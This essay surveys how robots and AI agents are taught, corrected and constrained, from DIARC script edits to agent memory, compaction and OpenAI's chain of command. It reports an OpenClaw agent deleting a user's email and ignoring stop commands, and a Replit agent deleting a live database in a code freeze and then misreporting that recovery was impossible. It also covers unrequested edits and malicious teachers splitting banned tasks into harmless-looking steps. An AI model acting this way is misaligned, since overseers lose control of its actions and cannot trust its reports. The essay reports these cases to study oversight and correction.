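The second way requires the task to be stored in a form that lets a person change its parts. Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues added this to DIARC in *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills* (2021). Their example is a household robot that makes pancakes. An owner who wants vegan ones should be able to tell it to use soy milk without teaching the whole recipe again.

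They point out that this is hard with other kinds of storage. Changing a few weights in a neural network might also change other skills. In a reinforcement learner, a programmer could change the action for one situation, but if the reward stays the same, further learning might change it back.

DIARC stores a task as an action script. The script for handing over an object has these parts:

- **Parameters:** the giver, the receiver and the object.
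- **Pre-condition:** the giver is holding the object.
- **Steps:** locate the receiver, move the object towards them, have them grasp it, and release it.
- **Operating condition**, which must stay true during the action: the giver is holding the object.
- **Post-conditions**, which are true if the action succeeds: the receiver is holding the object and the giver is not.

A script can also list what will be true if the action fails. Each step is either a basic action or another script.

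Three operators edit a script. If its steps are a₁; a₂; a₃ and the new step is b, they work like this:

- Inserting b after step 2 gives a₁; a₂; b; a₃.
- Deleting step 2 gives a₁; a₃.
- Replacing step 2 with b gives a₁; b; a₃.

The same operators add, remove and replace conditions.

In one demonstration, a teacher asks a robot to pass him a knife. The robot moves the knife straight forward and drops it out of his reach, because its script works only for someone directly in front of it. The teacher tells the robot to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me". DIARC swaps that one step and treats "me" as whoever is receiving the object, so the correction works for other people too.

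The teacher in this example already knew the script. A teacher who didn't know it could ask the robot for it. A robot that had learned to do squats described the task as raising its arms, crouching down and standing up. The teacher noticed a missing step and told the robot to lower its arms after standing up.

To check the operators, Frasca and colleagues generated 50 random scripts, made nine random edits to each, and compared the 450 results with edits they had made by hand. Every one matched. This is good evidence that DIARC makes the edit it is given, but it doesn't test whether DIARC correctly translates a teacher's instruction into the edit the teacher wanted. In the robot demonstrations, the teacher used a restricted set of sentences.

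People may also ask for the wrong edit. The researchers showed 31 people videos of robots making mistakes and asked them to choose the right correction from a list. For clearing a plate, where the robot had thrown the cutlery away with the food, 93% chose correctly. For the knife, 77% did, so almost a quarter would have told DIARC to make the wrong change, and it would have done exactly as told.

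### Which version the robot keeps

DIARC makes each edit on a copy of the script. If the edited copy has a different name, parameters, pre-conditions or effects, DIARC also keeps the original, to protect other scripts that rely on it. Otherwise, the copy overwrites the original.

The correction to the knife script changes only one step and overwrites the old version. In another demonstration, the teacher explains that showing someone a knife is like passing it without letting go. This creates a script with a new name, so the original and new scripts both remain, as they should.

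The rule works less well when the mistake is in a condition. Suppose the teacher adds a pre-condition that the robot may pass a knife only to someone who is looking at it. The edited script has a different pre-condition, so DIARC keeps the original as well, which lets the robot pass knives to people who are looking away. Frasca and colleagues don't describe how the robot would choose between the two. A teacher who adds a safety condition would need some way to stop the robot from using the old script.

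Copies can also preserve a mistake. DIARC stores the script for showing a knife separately from the passing script it was copied from. If the teacher had created the showing script before correcting the passing script, the robot would still move the knife straight forward when asked to show it.

A smaller risk is that DIARC changes only the first step that matches the teacher's description. If a script moves the knife forward twice, the second movement would stay as it was.

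### Edits that break other tasks

Overwriting removes the old version, but it also changes every task that uses the script. Suppose the robot had an exercise routine of repeated squats with its arms up, built from the original squat script. After the correction, it would wrongly lower its arms after every squat. Frasca and colleagues raise this case and leave it unsolved. Nothing would cause DIARC to keep the old script, because the edit changed only the steps. DIARC could detect the conflict only if the routine's script included a condition that the arms be up.

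At least 90% of the people in the study agreed that the robot should tell them if a change might affect its other behaviours. They had only watched videos, and it is easy to agree that a warning would be nice, but the squat case shows that it would be useful.

Seventeen years earlier, an office assistant had a limited version of such a warning. Blythe (2004) describes Tailor, a program that lets people change an assistant's procedures by typing a sentence. In one example, the assistant always asks for authorization before it buys a laptop. The user types "You don't need authorization when the cost is less than $2000", and Tailor makes that step depend on the price. It shows the user the change in English rather than code. The change can affect purchases already under way.

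Tailor also maps how the procedures fit together, including what information each one produces and uses. If a user makes a step optional but a later step needs its result, Tailor warns the user and suggests fixes. An edit may also do nothing, for example if a user relaxes a procedure's conditions but the procedures inside it keep the old ones.

*Task learning by instruction in a procedural reasoning system*, from Knowledge Capture and Discovery, demonstrates the warning with instructions for fixing drywall, a kind of plasterboard, to a ceiling. The user types "Don't use a drywall jack if you are a drywall expert". Step 3 places the sheet on the jack, so Tailor makes that step conditional. Step 6 then turns red because it depends on the sheet being on the jack. Tailor can't determine whether there is a problem, since something else might put the sheet there, so it leaves the decision to the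 user, who applies the condition to both steps.

*Task learning by instruction in tailor* (Blythe, 2005) reports a preliminary test in which people rephrased tips that readers had posted on the website eHow for Tailor. Almost all the participants managed to make every change.

Tailor found the conflict over the jack because step 6 had an explicit condition about the sheet. It would probably have missed the squat problem, because nobody had recorded that the exercise routine needed the robot's arms to stay up. Blythe acknowledges that any body of code leaves many such assumptions unstated. A current language model could read both scripts and might well notice the problem from their names alone, but it could also miss real conflicts or warn about harmless ones.

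### Editing a movement through tested functions

A script stores steps, but much of what robots learn is continuous movement. *IROSA* (Knauer, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) lets people change a learned movement by talking to a language model, without giving the model control of the robot. The model can only choose from a set of functions that the developers have tested, and fill in their parameters. The functions reject any values outside the permitted range.

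A robot arm learned from six demonstrations to move a metal ring from a box to a measuring device. If a user says "slow down between box and station", the model picks the function for speed and names the two objects. Ordinary code inside the function then works out which part of the movement lies between them.

Other requests add via-points, which are positions that the path must pass through. A via-point doesn't delete anything from the demonstrations. It prevails because the software treats it as far more precise. Suppose the demonstrations put the robot's hand at a height of 30 cm with a variance of 4, and a user adds a via-point at 40 cm with a variance of 0.01. Leaving out the smoothing between neighbouring points, the new height is roughly an average weighted by precision:

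(30/4 + 40/0.01) ÷ (1/4 + 1/0.01) ≈ 39.98 cm

*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) resembles Laird's method in that new knowledge overrides old knowledge without deleting it. The main difference is that the user can see the change before the robot moves, on a screen that shows the original path in blue and the new one in yellow. The user can inspect, move or delete any via-point, including those that came from a spoken request or a push on the arm.

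The IROSA researchers compared their system with OVITA, in which a language model writes code to change the path. They ran ten requests five times for each kind of change. IROSA used a model small enough to run on the group's own hardware, and they tested OVITA with the same model and with Google's Gemini:

| Kind of change | IROSA: understood / task completed | OVITA, same model | OVITA, Gemini |
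|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% / 100% | 10% / 30% | 100% / 100% |
| Correcting the path | 80% / 100% | 10% / 0% | 40% / 30% |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 100% / 100% | 60% / 0% | 40% / 30% |

IROSA already had functions for all three kinds of change, which gave it an advantage. OVITA can attempt requests such as "execute a spiral", for which IROSA has no function. Current models write much better code, so the gap has probably narrowed.

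IROSA's 80% success rate is its most important result for correction. In the other 20% of cases, the model made the requested change to the path but also changed the speed without being asked. Both changes were within the permitted ranges, so they passed the checks. The researchers suggest showing the user any response that uses more than one function before it takes effect, which would be a sensible default for any agent that edits its own tasks.

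A tested function may also do something slightly different from what its user expects. When someone asks IROSA to slow down by 50%, it makes each time interval 1.5 times as long, so the arm moves at two-thirds of its old speed. Many people would expect half.

The permitted ranges need testing too. For surface finishing, another task in the MOMO paper, the developers limited the contact force to 5–30 newtons by adding a margin around values that had worked in development. A force that is safe on a metal part could break a glass one, and the developers say that anyone who moves the system to a different setup must set the limits again.

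### What a teacher gets from each method

The methods differ in what the teacher can check and in how much of the old task survives:

| | Robo-Soar | DIARC's scripts | IROSA and MOMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher can inspect | Only the agent's behaviour | Steps, which the robot can describe aloud | Old and new paths, and each via-point |
| Whether the old version is gone | No | Only after some edits, and copies may remain | No, but the teacher can see what overrides it |
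| How quickly a change takes effect | After a guided review of the decisions involved | At once, after one sentence | In 2 to 3 seconds in the latest version, down from about 15 |
| Main side effect | The correction covers too many situations or too few | Other tasks that use the script change too | The model may add changes nobody requested |

For most household tasks, an explicit script seems the best of these. The teacher can hear what the robot will do, change one step, and hear the result. But many skills don't break down into named steps, and for those a display like MOMO's is a good substitute.

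Whether the old version should disappear depends on why the teacher changed it. Someone who switches to soy milk for one guest will want the ordinary recipe back, while someone who corrects a dangerous way of passing knives wants to be sure the robot will never use it again. Programmers commonly use version control, which stores old versions of a program separately from the one that runs. A robot could likewise archive every replaced script where its action selection can't reach it. The teacher could then restore the old recipe, but the robot couldn't fall back on the old way of passing a knife. DIARC keeps some originals, but in the same database as the scripts the robot runs.

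## Where a foundation-model agent keeps what it has been taught

DIARC keeps its scripts in one database, so a programmer can look there to see what the robot has learned. A foundation-model agent may keep its lessons in several places. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that the knowledge behind a successful run can be spread across the model's behaviour, the files the agent has built up, and the decisions it made during the run. A teacher who corrects one copy of a lesson may therefore leave another uncorrected.

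Suppose a user tells an office agent to get her approval of every draft before emailing a customer. The rule could be in the current context, the text the software gives the model for its next decision. It could also be a line in a memory file, which the software keeps between sessions, or part of a stored skill, meaning written instructions or code for one kind of task. Or the developer could train it into the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

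| | Current context | Memory file | Stored skill | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a lesson enters | The user types it | The user or the agent writes a note | Someone writes it, or the agent saves what worked | The developer trains on examples |
| Whether the teacher can read it | Yes, until the software condenses it | Yes, if the product shows the file | Yes, but code may need a programmer | No |
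| How to change it | Give a new instruction; the old one stays in the text | Edit or delete the line | Edit the file | Train again |
| What happens in a conflict | The model weighs both instructions each time | The same, if the software loads both | The agent may load either skill; code runs as written | The outcome shows only in behaviour |
| How it gets lost | The session ends, or a summary omits it | Someone overwrites it, or the software doesn't load it | The agent doesn't load it, or a program it relies on changes | Later training weakens it |

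### Instructions that arrive over several turns

A lesson in the current context takes effect immediately, but the model may still handle it badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later turns add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last piece will give three hours as the answer. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so the right answer is five hours, and the model has to abandon its earlier answer.

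The 15 models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. To check that the splitting itself was not to blame, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores then stayed at about 95% of the original level. The tasks closest to an agent's work required the model to write commands for software tools:

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
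|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

When an instruction was spread over several messages, the models' good runs got only 16% worse across all the tasks, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. A teacher who gives a lesson this way and sees it work once therefore has little evidence that it will work again.

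Laban and colleagues found that models attempted full answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those assumptions. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so they may give too little to a correction in the middle of a long conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Removing the model's earlier replies from the context partly restored its performance on the maths problems. In one case, the model invented a detail and carried it from turn to turn until it led to a wrong answer.

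Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models questions to answer using document search. Answers were 11.7% worse on average when the question arrived over several turns, and differences between runs grew by 47%. The tasks were different and most of the models were small, so this smaller drop isn't evidence of progress. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026.

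Real users rarely split a request into such small fragments, but Laban and colleagues found a large loss of reliability even with instructions split into only two pieces. The tests also left out users who change their minds. Laban suspects that such users would cause steeper drops, and people who correct an agent have often changed their minds.

Repeating the instructions helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with one piece per turn. When each message repeated everything the user had said so far, it scored 65.3. Restating everything once at the end raised the score to 76.6, but in a real conversation nobody knows which turn will be the last. The researchers advise collecting all the requests into one message and starting a new conversation with it.

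Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, automate something similar. They attribute the losses to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, so they add a component that draws on past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. They report that this significantly reduces the losses. The rewritten instruction is still a guess about what the user meant, so it would be sensible for the agent to show it to the user before acting on it.

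### When the context fills up

Long contexts are expensive. In an example from Epoch AI, the stored text sent with one request to Claude Opus 5 costs $0.05 at 100,000 tokens and $0.45 at 900,000. An agent makes a new request at every step. Long contexts may also make models less reliable. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found this in tests of 18 models, even on simple tasks. However, Chroma sells search software for AI systems, so it has an interest in the result.

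Agent software often condenses the older part of a session into a summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI's Codex does this by default before the context reaches 272,000 tokens. A standing instruction given in that older part survives only if the summary includes it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of an AI agent that she was running on her own computer with a program called OpenClaw. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. It began deleting her email, though reports differ on how much it deleted.

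A screenshot on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows Yue trying to stop the agent. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, told it to stop a minute later, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and its code included a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

The explanation about compaction is plausible, but it comes from Yue alone. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after several new ones. The software may have held her messages back until the agent finished what it was doing, but that is only a guess.

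The weeks of testing could not have revealed a problem with compaction, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Testing whether an agent will keep a rule requires sessions at least as long as the real ones.

The software can also lose information by accident. Willison (2026) describes a Claude Code fault that Anthropic disclosed. In March 2026 the company began clearing the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive even though the model itself had not changed.

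### Memory files and stored skills

A memory file stays on disk, so compaction doesn't erase it. The user can write in it directly or ask the agent to remember something. Software can also add notes automatically. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that uses the record of a finished task to work out which decisions led to each outcome, then turns those findings into tips for later runs.

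Working out the cause is the step most likely to go wrong. Such a system could repeat IMPROV's mistake, for example by recording that an action doesn't work even though the user stopped it only because a baby was asleep. But a tip in plain English is much easier to find and delete than a Soar rule, if the user knows the file exists. Yue's search for "be proactive" lines suggests that even an expert can have trouble finding every copy of an instruction.

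A note helps only if it reaches the model when it is needed. Some software loads the whole file every time, and some searches it for relevant notes. Handa and Azad's results suggest how a search can fail. Compared with the single-message version, answers scored 5.1 points lower when their software searched with the whole conversation and 7.1 points lower when it searched with only the latest message. If the office worker writes "OK, send it", a search based on those words may not find her rule about customers. Rules like this would be safer in a file that the software always loads.

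Even when the information is available, the model may mix it up with something else. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well personal agents used evidence from their own history as the state of the conversation changed. GPT-5 scored 94.0% for retention and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5's failures shifted from declining to answer toward confusing where the evidence came from. An agent with this weakness might remember that somebody approved a draft but misremember which one.

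Choosing among stored skills is another problem. The software typically shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model loads the full version when a task seems to need it. If an outdated skill and a current one both fit the task, the model may follow the outdated one. And if a user corrects the agent in conversation but nobody edits the skill file, the old version returns in the next session.

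A skill written as code runs the same way regardless of what else is in the context. The office worker could have a function for customer emails that sends nothing until she clicks a button. She would no longer depend on the model to apply her rule, as long as the agent had no other way to send email.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The program was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change it. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent later acknowledged disregarding this instruction and wrote that it had "panicked".

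That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of what led to it. The agent's messages show that it could refer to the instruction afterwards, but not whether the instruction was in its context when it deleted the data. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

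Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these measures requires the model to remember anything. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if the agent has lost or misread every instruction. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee which actions to block, while a user can type a new rule at any moment.

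### Lessons in the weights

Training suits lessons that nearly every user would want the model to learn. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to cope with instructions that arrive in pieces. It trained them to hold off on a full answer until the final turn, then answer as they would have if given the complete instruction at once. On such instructions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Gains were consistent across five models, even with only about 100 instructions per task.

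A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, and compaction can't remove it. But the weights are a poor place for one office worker's rule about emails, because she can't read or change them. Researchers have developed ways to replace a single fact by adjusting a small part of a model, but her rule is harder to isolate because it has to apply to every kind of email to every customer. DIARC's developers warned that changing a few weights may alter other skills, and that risk applies here too.

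### Letting the language model propose and a task learner store

Another approach is to use the language model only as a source of suggestions and keep the learned task in an explicit store. Kirk, Wray and Laird argue in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (2023) that language models and cognitive agents, such as those built in Soar, complement each other. A language model has broad knowledge but is unreliable, and it usually doesn't learn from the home or office where it works. A Soar agent can check a suggestion against its surroundings and remember the result, but it starts out knowing very little.

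*Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that builds on the Rosie project and tidies a simulated kitchen with 30 objects. Rosie asked its teacher for the goal of each new task, whereas this agent asks GPT-3 first. For a glass in the dish rack, GPT-3 first suggested putting it in the dishwasher and turning the dishwasher on, and the teacher said no. GPT-3 then suggested putting it in the cupboard and closing the door, and the teacher said yes. The agent stored that goal and searched for the actions to achieve it, and chunking turned the solution into rules.

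The agent achieved 54.3% of the goals when it accepted GPT-3's most likely suggestion without asking, and all of them when a teacher checked the suggestions. The teacher used 360 words, compared with 757 when giving every goal and action, but accepted only 30% of the suggestions.

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, describe an improved method called STARS, which filters the suggestions first:

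1. The agent collects many possible goals from the language model.
2. It imagines using each one, and checks whether it understands the words, can see the objects mentioned and can move them.
3. If a suggestion fails, it tells the language model why, for example that it can't see a cabinet, and gets new suggestions.
4. It asks the language model to choose the most reasonable of the goals that passed.
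5. It asks the user whether that goal is right. After a "no" it offers another, and if the user rejects them all, it asks for the correct goal.
6. It stores the goal and learns how to achieve it, as before.

The researchers compared STARS with the earlier method, which did no filtering:

| Task | Earlier method, no user checks | STARS, no user checks | STARS with user checks | User's words with checks, earlier method and STARS |
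|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a kitchen (35 objects) | 52.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 403 and 127 |
| Store groceries (15 objects) | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% | 92 and 44 |
| Organise an office (12 objects) | 35.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 184 and 60 |

The 100% scores overstate the agent's ability, because the user supplied the right goal whenever all the suggestions were wrong. The main gain was that the user had less work to do. Most answers were now a single word, and users accepted between 69% and 94% of the goals the agent proposed.

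Some checks will always be necessary, because the language model has no information about where a particular family keeps its cereal. Others make up for missing information that can be supplied in advance. The robot couldn't tell clean mugs from dirty ones. When the researchers told the language model to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, and gave it a few similar facts, the kitchen score without user checks rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

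On a second run, the agent completed each task from a two-word command, without using the language model or asking anything. Compaction and changes to the language model can no longer affect what it has learned. But what it learned from a mistaken "yes" also lasts, because Soar doesn't erase rules.

*VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) combines the two kinds of system differently, using GPT models to interpret the teacher's words and ordinary code to control the lesson. A GPT model splits a command into steps, matches each step to an action VAL can already perform, and picks the objects involved. If a step has no match, VAL asks "How do I do that?" and processes the answer the same way, until every step consists of actions it can perform. A GPT model then names the new task and determines which objects can vary, and VAL stores the task as a tree of steps that it can carry out without a language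 model.

Twelve experienced programmers tried to teach VAL to make onion soup in a cooking video game. Nine got it to cook and deliver the soup, two got it only to cook the soup, and one completed no stage. VAL asked them to approve each interpretation. They approved 93% of the ways it split commands and 88% of its choices of objects. They also approved 97% of its matches to known actions when it used GPT-4, compared with 82% when it used GPT-3.5. If these errors are independent, even the GPT-4 version would get all three right only about 79% of the time (0.93 × 0.88 × 0.97). Many participants found the approvals tedious, but multi-step lessons would often have gone wrong without them.

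VAL also has an undo button, which returns both the game and VAL's knowledge to their state at the previous prompt. Ten of the 12 participants used it, typically about six times. In a real kitchen, the button could still remove what VAL had learned, but it couldn't reverse physical actions such as chopping an onion. One participant asked VAL to edit a single step of a plan, which it can't do.

An explicit store can hold only what its designers gave it a way to represent. More than 70% of the language model's suggestions for the kitchen, and 85% of those for the office, failed because the agent couldn't interpret them, see the objects or carry them out. Some of these were presumably sensible but used a word outside the agent's vocabulary. The tasks also let the agent deal with each object separately. VAL started with two actions, moving and pressing the space bar, and can't learn conditions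 such as "only if nobody is allergic to onions".

A language model can help with the translation. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) uses one to turn an ordinary description of a type of problem into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system can use. But the result still has to fit that system's format. "Get my approval before you email a customer" could become an explicit condition that a program checks every time, but "Don't sound pushy" would have to remain as text for a language model to interpret again for each email.

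## Prohibitions, refusals and whose instructions count

The office worker's rule that the agent must not send customer emails until she has approved the drafts is a prohibition. Prohibitions are harder to check than other lessons. A teacher who shows a robot how to pick up a block can watch it pick one up, but an agent that doesn't do something banned may be following the ban or may have held off for some other reason.

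### "Never grasp green blocks"

In one of Huffman and Laird's examples, a teacher tells Instructo-Soar never to grasp green blocks. The agent tries to explain the ban as it explains other instructions, by simulating the action. It expects grasping a green block to have a bad result. Because the teacher hasn't mentioned a goal, the agent judges the result by a permanent background goal that the researchers call "maintaining happiness". Nothing in the agent's knowledge makes holding a green block bad, so the explanation fails and the agent asks the teacher why.

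If the teacher answers "Trust me", the agent has to guess what was bad about the imagined result. It blames everything in it at once, namely that there is a green block and that the hand is holding it. From this it learns roughly the following:

*If the hand is holding a green block, the situation is bad. Reject any proposal to grasp a green block.*

The agent usually asks the teacher to approve its guesses, but this one is so narrow that it doesn't bother.

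The teacher can instead answer "Green blocks are explosive". The agent already knows that touching something explosive may set it off, so it can now complete the explanation, and it learns something broader:

*If a block is green, it is highly explosive. Reject any proposal to grasp a highly explosive object.*

If the teacher later mentions that blue blocks are explosive too, the agent will leave them alone without a second ban, whereas the rule from "Trust me" covers only green blocks.

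A reason can also show when a ban ends. If someone tells an office agent not to share the March figures "because the auditors haven't checked them", the agent can work out when sharing them will be fine. But a false reason does more damage than a false ban. If green blocks are harmless, the second agent will still treat them as explosive in every task that involves explosives. Instructo-Soar couldn't recover from false knowledge, so its teacher would have had trouble lifting either ban.

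### Reaching the bad state by another route

Both rules reject grasping, but a teacher can get the same result without using the word "grasp". Suppose the teacher has the agent move its open hand down around an explosive block and then says "Close the gripper". The agent has no rule against closing its hand, so it does. It then recognises that it is in a bad state, opens its hand, and learns not to close it around explosive objects.

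Opening the hand does little good if the block has already exploded. Huffman and Laird could have had the agent work out in advance every action that might lead to the bad state, from every possible starting point. They decided against this because the number of situations is huge and the agent would have to repeat the work whenever it learned a new action. The agent could also have simulated each action just before taking it. They thought this would suit dangerous surroundings but not safe ones where the agent is short of time, and Instructo-Soar couldn't switch between checking and not checking.

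A designer today could reserve the check for actions that are hard to reverse. The agent would still miss any danger it didn't know about, because an imagined run contains only the effects the agent can predict.

### What a robot checks before it agrees

Instructo-Soar asked for reasons, but it took the teacher's right to give orders for granted. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, gave robots that run on DIARC a way to turn commands down. They list five conditions that a command has to meet before the robot accepts it:

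1. **Knowledge.** The robot knows how to do it.
2. **Capacity.** The robot is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing.** The robot can do it now, given its other goals.
4. **Social role.** The robot's relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. **Permissibility.** Doing it would not violate any principle.

A kitchen robot asked to grind an onion might fail the first condition if nobody had taught it how, the second if its arm was broken, the third if it was carrying a hot pan, the fourth if a stranger made the request, and the fifth if somebody's fingers were in the blender. Briggs and Scheutz point out that most earlier robots could refuse only when they lacked the knowledge or ability to do a task.

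The last two conditions enter a single rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the outcome the speaker wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to achieve φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. Whether it is obliged depends on the speaker's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do most things, but there are some goals that only an administrator can set. The robot is permitted to leave φ undone whenever φ might harm anyone, including the robot.

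In their demonstration, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stands near the edge of a table, and a person tells it to walk forward. It starts to, but its sonar detects the edge, so it stops and says there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the command, the robot has already recorded the missing support, so it refuses without trying and says that walking forward is unsafe. The person then says "I will catch you". The robot agrees, and at the next command it walks off the edge. According to Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, it stepped into the person's arms.

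The safety rule allows for exceptions, and the promise presumably created one. The rules that Briggs and Scheutz describe don't make the robot check whether the person is close enough to catch it, or honest. The robot therefore questions the person's command but accepts a promise from the same person without question. This protects the robot from someone who hasn't noticed the edge, but not from someone who wants it to fall and is willing to lie about catching it.

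A robot could ask for better evidence, such as a camera image of outstretched arms. It could also accept reassurances only about harm to itself. An owner can reasonably choose to risk their own robot, but a robot shouldn't take anybody's word that it is safe to swing a ladder near a child.

The researchers also demonstrated a refusal based on the speaker's role. All of these are single demonstrations with no success rates. The researchers wrote the robot's explanations by hand for each type of failure.

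### Teachers with bad intentions

Laird and colleagues worried about dishonest teachers in their 2017 article. The main advantage of an ITL agent is that it can learn things its makers didn't anticipate, so they can't list everything it must not learn. After Microsoft's experience with Tay, the researchers expected some people to try to teach agents offensive, malicious or dangerous tasks. They distinguished this from ordinary hacking, which already got plenty of attention. A malicious teacher can use the agent's normal ability to learn, without breaking into anything.

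Such a teacher could deliberately exploit the gap in Instructo-Soar's ban by dividing a forbidden task into steps that are each acceptable. Suppose someone tells a household robot to switch off the alarm, then unlock the back door, then go and charge in the bedroom. A robot that checks each command separately may find nothing wrong, so it would have to consider the commands' combined effect.

The harm can also come later, when somebody else gives the command. Suppose a visitor teaches the robot that "lock up for the night" ends with unlocking the back door. When the owner uses the phrase a week later, the robot knows the task, is able to do it, and is taking the command from someone entitled to give it. Briggs and Scheutz's fourth condition concerns who gives the command, not who taught the task. The robot could record who taught each task, so that the owner could review and delete everything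 the visitor had taught. The review would be easier if the tasks were scripts that the robot could read aloud, as DIARC's are.

### Refusing a task and refusing a correction

Given such dangers, it seems right for an agent to refuse some commands. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, consider it critical that robots be able to reject commands that could harm people or violate norms. A robot that refuses a task usually just does nothing, so people can do the job themselves or find out why it refused. They lose those options if the robot refuses to stop or to accept a change.

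Applying the five conditions to every instruction would blur this difference. Suppose a guest sees a robot about to step on the cat and shouts "Stop!" The guest is not the robot's supervisor, and the robot is busy with something its owner asked for, so the third and fourth conditions would allow it to carry on. The robot should therefore obey a stop command without checking those conditions, and permissibility should affect only how it halts.

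One reasonable division for a kitchen robot would be this:

| Instruction | May the robot refuse? | Who should be able to give it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Grind the onion" | Yes, and it should explain why | Anyone the owner allows to use the robot |
| "Stop" | No, though it may put down a hot pan first | Anyone nearby |
| "Do it this way from now on" | It may decline the new way, but it must give up the old one | The owner |
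| "Drop the rule about the lid" | It may object, but it must not obstruct the change | Whoever is responsible for the rule |

If anyone can stop the robot, a bored child can delay dinner. That is a minor problem in a kitchen, but the same rule would be unacceptable for a robot that guards a warehouse, because burglars could stop it too.

The last row is the hardest to apply. Suppose a man the robot has never seen says he is from the manufacturer and tells it to drop its rule against running the blender with the lid off, because he has to test the motor. If he is from the manufacturer, refusing delays a correction by someone responsible for the robot, but if he isn't, complying removes the rule for everyone in the house.

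Checking takes a few minutes, while wrongly dropping a safety rule could get somebody hurt, so by the value-of-asking rule the robot should check first unless it is almost certain that the man is genuine. It must check with someone else, such as the owner, because the man's own assurance is no better evidence than "I will catch you".

While it waits, the robot can leave the blender off and tell the owner about the request. If the man tries to unplug the robot, it shouldn't stop him, because a robot that defends its own power supply is more dangerous than one that an impostor can switch off. The owner is responsible for keeping strangers away from the plug, for instance by locking the front door.

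With this solution, an agent that disliked a change could keep finding reasons to doubt whoever asked for it. It is safer to make standing depend on something the agent doesn't judge, such as a password or a key. Once the man has entered the right code, the robot has to accept the change, even if it still considers the rule a good one and says so. Codes can be stolen, but people know how to replace them, whereas an agent that decides for itself whom to recognise is much harder to deal with.

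### Who may instruct a GPT model

An AI company constantly faces unverified claims of authority, since any user can type that they work there. OpenAI deals with this by ranking instructions in a "chain of command" in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

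The latest version is from 29 October 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes its five levels of rules:

| Level | Who can set aside a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, whatever they write in the conversation |
| System | Only OpenAI, which adjusts these rules to the setting and the user's age |
| Developer | Developers |
| User | Users, if they say so explicitly |
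| Guideline | Users, even without saying so, if the context makes it clear |

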